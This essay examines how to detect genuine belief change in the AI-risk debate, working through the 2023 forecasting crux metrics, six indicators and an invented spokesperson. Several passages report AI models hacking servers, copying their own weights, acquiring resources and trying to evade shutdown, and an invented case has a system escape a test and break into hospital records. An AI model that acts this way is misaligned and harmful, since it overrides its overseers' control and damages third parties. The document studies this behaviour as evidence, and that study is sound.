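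The incidents most plausibly changed OpenAI's view of its own test environments. Its new precautions address the specific faults its investigation found, use computing power that could have gone into research, and cover work the public never sees. There is much less reason to think any of the governments or companies has changed its mind about the race. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, too short to show whether it would stay behind a competitor for a year. Bessent's stated aims for the talks with China did not include the speed of development, so neither government has had to say whether it would accept a joint slowdown.

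## What would show that an assumption has changed?

It is easier to tell whether someone has changed an assumption if they said beforehand what would change it. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical of the danger, tried to do this. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on 37 questions, nearly all about events before 2030. They estimated how likely each event was, and what probability they would give to an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The organisers then calculated what probability each participant should give if it didn't.

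### Measuring a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions on two measures. The first, value of information, is how much one person expects to learn from the answer, and the second, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people's views should be once they both know it.

One of their examples is a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She names an event that she thinks is 20% likely, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment research. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. These have to average out to what she believes now:

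0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged 20%, she would be expecting her own estimate to fall, and she ought to lower it today. Her estimate will either drop by 18.8 points or rise by 4.7, so the movement she should expect is

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 points

A sceptic whose estimate is 1% also names an event that is 20% likely. His estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 1%, and his estimate would move up or down by only about 0.9 percentage points on average.

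But a risk that more than triples is a large change of view, even if it began at 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic measure, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If somebody moves from an estimate *p* to a better estimate *q*, she can expect her score to improve by

*K*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

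Let *c* be the chance of the event, *u* the person's present estimate of catastrophe, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ her estimates if the event does and doesn't happen. Then

value of information = *c* × *K*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *K*(*u*₀, *u*)

With logarithms to base 10, this comes to 0.0127 for the concerned person and 0.0023 for the sceptic. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the most either could learn, would be worth 0.244 to her and 0.024 to him. Her crux therefore provides about 5% of her maximum and his provides over 9% of his, so the sceptic's question is better relative to what he has left to learn.

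For two people with estimates *a* and *b*, the disagreement is *K*(*a*, *b*) + *K*(*b*, *a*). This simplifies to the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds. The value of discrimination is

disagreement now − (*c* × disagreement if it happens + (1 − *c*) × disagreement if it doesn't)

The two people may disagree about *c*, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the answer should bring their views closer together, and a negative result means it should move them further apart.

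Rosenberg and colleagues work this out for a sceptic, whom they call Blake, and a concerned participant, whom they call Yael. Blake saw a 15% chance that testers will find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Yael's estimate was 31.5%, and the two combine to about 22%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
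| If testers find it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The expected disagreement is 0.466, a little over 5% lower than it is now. (Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, apparently by taking the same percentage off 22.7. A plain average of the two gaps gives 21.7.) Blake's view hardly changes in either case. If testers did find these abilities, the two would disagree more than they do now. The question counts as a good shared crux because, by the pair's own estimates, testers will probably not find the abilities, and Yael would then be a little less worried.

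### What the cruxes showed

That question was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The table compares it with some other questions. The median estimates before any of these events were about 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: how likely | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: how likely | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
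|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

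The sceptics would change their views after a demonstration of dangerous behaviour, and the concerned group would change theirs after progress in alignment research. A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's view.

Both groups would follow peers they trusted, but the sceptics would mostly ignore the alignment researchers. One sceptic said that "if they don't convince me now", he wasn't sure he should follow them later. The concerned group thought the researchers would probably not become less worried, and in that case would worry more itself. The question about these researchers would therefore push the median pair about 10% further apart.

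Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in both groups expected their estimate of the risk to stay the same if American growth sped up, if a law required tests before release, or if AI wrote academic reviews and best-selling apps. Much of the public debate is about news of this kind, and people on either side can accept it without changing their estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped for stronger cruxes. It suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer, because otherwise they would already disagree less. An exception can be two people who agree that AGI would carry a 60% risk of catastrophe, when one is 99% sure that AGI is coming and the other is 99% sure that it isn't. In the institute's version of this example, learning whether AGI is coming would remove about 40% of their disagreement.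 The two groups in 2023 were not in that position, because both expected powerful AI this century.

The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to learn. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or higher. But the sceptics may have underestimated how often events would surprise them. The two groups disagreed about how likely the dangerous abilities were, and they could have bet on it. If the concerned group was right, the median sceptic stood to learn over 100 times as much from that question as he expected.

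The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. The organisers did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. Each group had only eleven people, so much of the sceptics' ranking of the questions was noise.

### Has anyone found the dangerous abilities?

The crux is met only if, by 31 December 2030, METR or a project with similar aims concludes that state-of-the-art models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". Realistic tests count as well as real events.

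There is now good evidence that AI models can copy themselves. In 2025 Pan and colleagues showed that models could do this on machines they already had access to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, showed that models could also hack into the machines first. Three models whose weights anyone can download each hacked a vulnerable server, copied over their weights and the software needed to run them, and started a replica that went on to attack another target. One chain of copies ran through three such steps. The best of the three models succeeded at least 33% of the time, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while the older GPT-5 scored 0%. These results are also evidence about the second ability, because servers are a resource, but a server that researchers have left open to attack is easier to acquire than most.

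Evading deactivation is harder to show. In an experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an automatic process kept closing services to free up computing resources, and each agent had to keep its own service running. Two older models copied themselves in 80% and 100% of the tests, but neither managed the escape that would have saved its service. OpenAI was also able to shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

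These findings don't settle the crux. They come close to meeting the first two parts of its wording but leave the third open. They also come from different models in different settings, whereas the crux requires an evaluator to conclude that state-of-the-art models have all three abilities.

Even a clear yes might change less than the organisers hoped. One sceptic objected in advance that the abilities might appear only in a weak form ("Yes, but only barely") and that the finding would lead people to build better safeguards. Some of the concerned participants would take the finding as a sign that danger was closer, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time.

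### Six indicators

Six indicators can help outsiders tell whether an assumption has changed or only a date or script has. Four of them are signs that the assumption has changed. The other two, new arguments for an old conclusion and redefined terms, suggest that the conclusion came before the reasoning.

The clearest sign that an assumption has changed is that someone named an event and a new estimate in a dated statement, then moved that far when the event occurred. Paul Christiano's forecasts before the Mathematical Olympiad bet can be checked this way. The weakness of this test is that people are poor at predicting their own reactions. The 2023 organisers asked one question twice, about two AI disasters of increasing size. With ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant said that such disasters would put the risk at 37%. With about an hour, the answer was 17%, presumably because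 more people had thought about how governments would respond. So someone who doesn't update as they said they would may have thought harder about the question since.

A matched panel can show that an assumption has changed if its questions separate how dangerous AI is from when it will arrive. A pessimist who moves the arrival of powerful AI from 2080 to 2120 will lower her estimate of catastrophe "by 2100", even if she thinks AI is as dangerous as ever. A better question is how likely a catastrophe would be if powerful AI existed. Small differences in wording can also look like a change of mind. The sceptics' median estimate was about 0.1% for an existential catastrophe, but 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. Replacing the first question with the second would produce an apparent tenfold rise in concern.

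If two camps really are converging, the gap between them should narrow in log-odds as well as in percentage points. If nobody has found the dangerous abilities by 2030, the gap between Blake and Yael would shrink by 15% in points but by only 4% in log-odds, and her odds would still be more than 120 times his. Log-odds, however, can exaggerate changes between very small probabilities. The lowest estimate among the sceptics was 0.0000001% at the start of the project and 0.0001% at the end. A person who made that move would close about a third of the log-odds gap to somebody at 25%, even though both of that person's estimates mean "practically never" and a few misplaced zeros could account for the difference.

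The size of a sacrifice depends on what the person would have done under her old belief. A company that delays a product it hadn't finished has given up nothing. Even a real sacrifice may be a response to lawsuits or customers rather than a sign of changed belief. The absence of sacrifice can mislead too. Someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe still has reason to save for a pension, because she sees an 80% chance of growing old, though people sometimes accuse such pessimists of insincerity. Many people who argue about AI also have no product or project to shelve or pause.

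When someone offers new arguments for an unchanged conclusion, the simplest test is to compare two dated texts, mark which premises were dropped and which were added, and check whether the stated probability changed. It usually should, because only about 6% of the podcast guests' conclusions in *Why They Disagree* rested on more than one line of argument, so losing a premise would normally weaken a conclusion until something replaced it. But a premise that looks new may be an old one that the speaker had left unstated. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise.

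Redefined terms are the easiest to miss, because speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated. Suppose a sceptic says that passing a certain benchmark would be AGI, and after a model passes it says that AGI requires something more. The test is whether the new event makes the old claim false under the old definition. But a benchmark can turn out to be a bad measure, and some people said so beforehand. In the joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in 2025 that AI might soon beat the best humans even on the first three versions of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, but said that a high score on a test doesn't mean that the underlying job is easy to automate. So they can refuse to call such a system AGI without redefining anything. Redefinition can also make AGI easier to reach, as when a company loosens the definition so that it can announce that it has built AGI.

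### One spokesperson at two dates

Ruth Hallam is an invented spokesperson for an invented association of AI developers. In March 2025 she tells a newspaper:

"People will stay in control of AI, because developers test it in sealed environments. There is an even chance that this century will bring AGI, by which I mean a system that can do a skilled office worker's job for a week without help. I put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%. If a system escaped from a test and attacked a stranger's computers, I would raise that to 5% and support compulsory inspections."

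The following year, a system escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's records. In an independent trial, another system does a week of skilled office work without help. In November 2026 Hallam says:

"The escape surprised nobody in the industry. Developers now have a second AI watching every agent, so people will stay in control. I put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 2%. Our members held back two products for six weeks while their insurers checked the new monitoring, and we welcome voluntary inspections. A system would have to run a company for a year to count as AGI, and that is a long way off."

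| Indicator | What her statements show |
|---|---|
| Condition stated in advance | The event happened. Her estimate rose by one point instead of four, and she now wants inspections to be voluntary |
| Same question about risk | 1% became 2% |
| Gap in log-odds | The gap to a pessimist who stays at 20% shrank by 22%, though by only 5% in percentage points |
| Costly action | Two products came out six weeks late, perhaps because insurers insisted |
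| New arguments | Monitoring replaced sealed environments, and the conclusion stayed the same |
| Redefined terms | AGI used to mean a week of office work and now means a year of running a company |

Hallam's estimate doubled from 1% to 2% because AI turned out to be more capable than she expected. Her view of how dangerous AGI would be did not change. If a catastrophe could come only from AGI, her 2025 estimate was a 50% chance of AGI multiplied by a 2% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. By her original definition, AGI had arrived by 2026, so the first number rose to 100% while the second stayed at 2%. The new definition of AGI makes this hard to see.

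Her claim that the escape surprised nobody doesn't fit her figures either. If her estimate was 1%, and an escape would have raised it to 5%, she can't have thought an escape more than 20% likely.

Hallam has replaced a supporting assumption and kept her core one. She may be right to keep it, since a second AI might catch what a sealed environment lets through. But she has not kept to the condition she set, and she hasn't said what would count against the new safeguard. An interviewer should ask her how badly the monitoring would have to fail for her to sincerely say 5%.

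### Tracking the debate as it goes on

At the end of their joint essay in Asterisk, the two teams wrote that they were working together on measures that would show which of their two predicted futures was coming before it arrived. Most benchmark scores can't show this, because both teams expect high scores.

The essay contains some measurable differences. The *AI 2027* team treats RE-Bench and HCAST, two collections of research and software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scores are weak evidence of how well AI would do real jobs, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Researchers could compare gains on those tests with how much faster AI companies complete research projects.

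The teams also disagree about how long AI will keep making absurd mistakes on simple tasks such as booking a flight. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will plausibly fix this within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Counting failures on the same tasks each year would start to provide evidence for one side well before anybody built strong AGI.

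A reader of the essay raised a harder case, in which AI does 60–70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 but people still have to supply the original ideas. The reader asked whether the *AI 2027* team would then accept that AI was still a normal technology. Unless both teams agree in advance how to interpret such a result, each will be able to cite it as support for its own view.

Researchers could use repeated text analysis to follow people who would never join a panel. *Why They Disagree* compares different speakers, but its method could also compare one speaker at two dates. Yann LeCun, for example, has been on the Lex Fridman podcast several times, so researchers could list the premises he dropped, added or kept between appearances and see whether his conclusions changed with them. Doing this for many speakers would show whether people tend to give up causal premises, which are often core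 assumptions, or mainly replace their facts and forecasts.

This method would have two main problems. A premise may be missing from the later interview only because the host didn't ask about it, so researchers would need interviews on closely matched topics. The models also fill in unstated premises by assuming that the speaker's argument is coherent, so if someone gave up the reason for a conclusion but kept the conclusion, the models might invent a new reason. Running the analysis twice on the same interview would give some idea of the error, since any difference in premises would come from the models.
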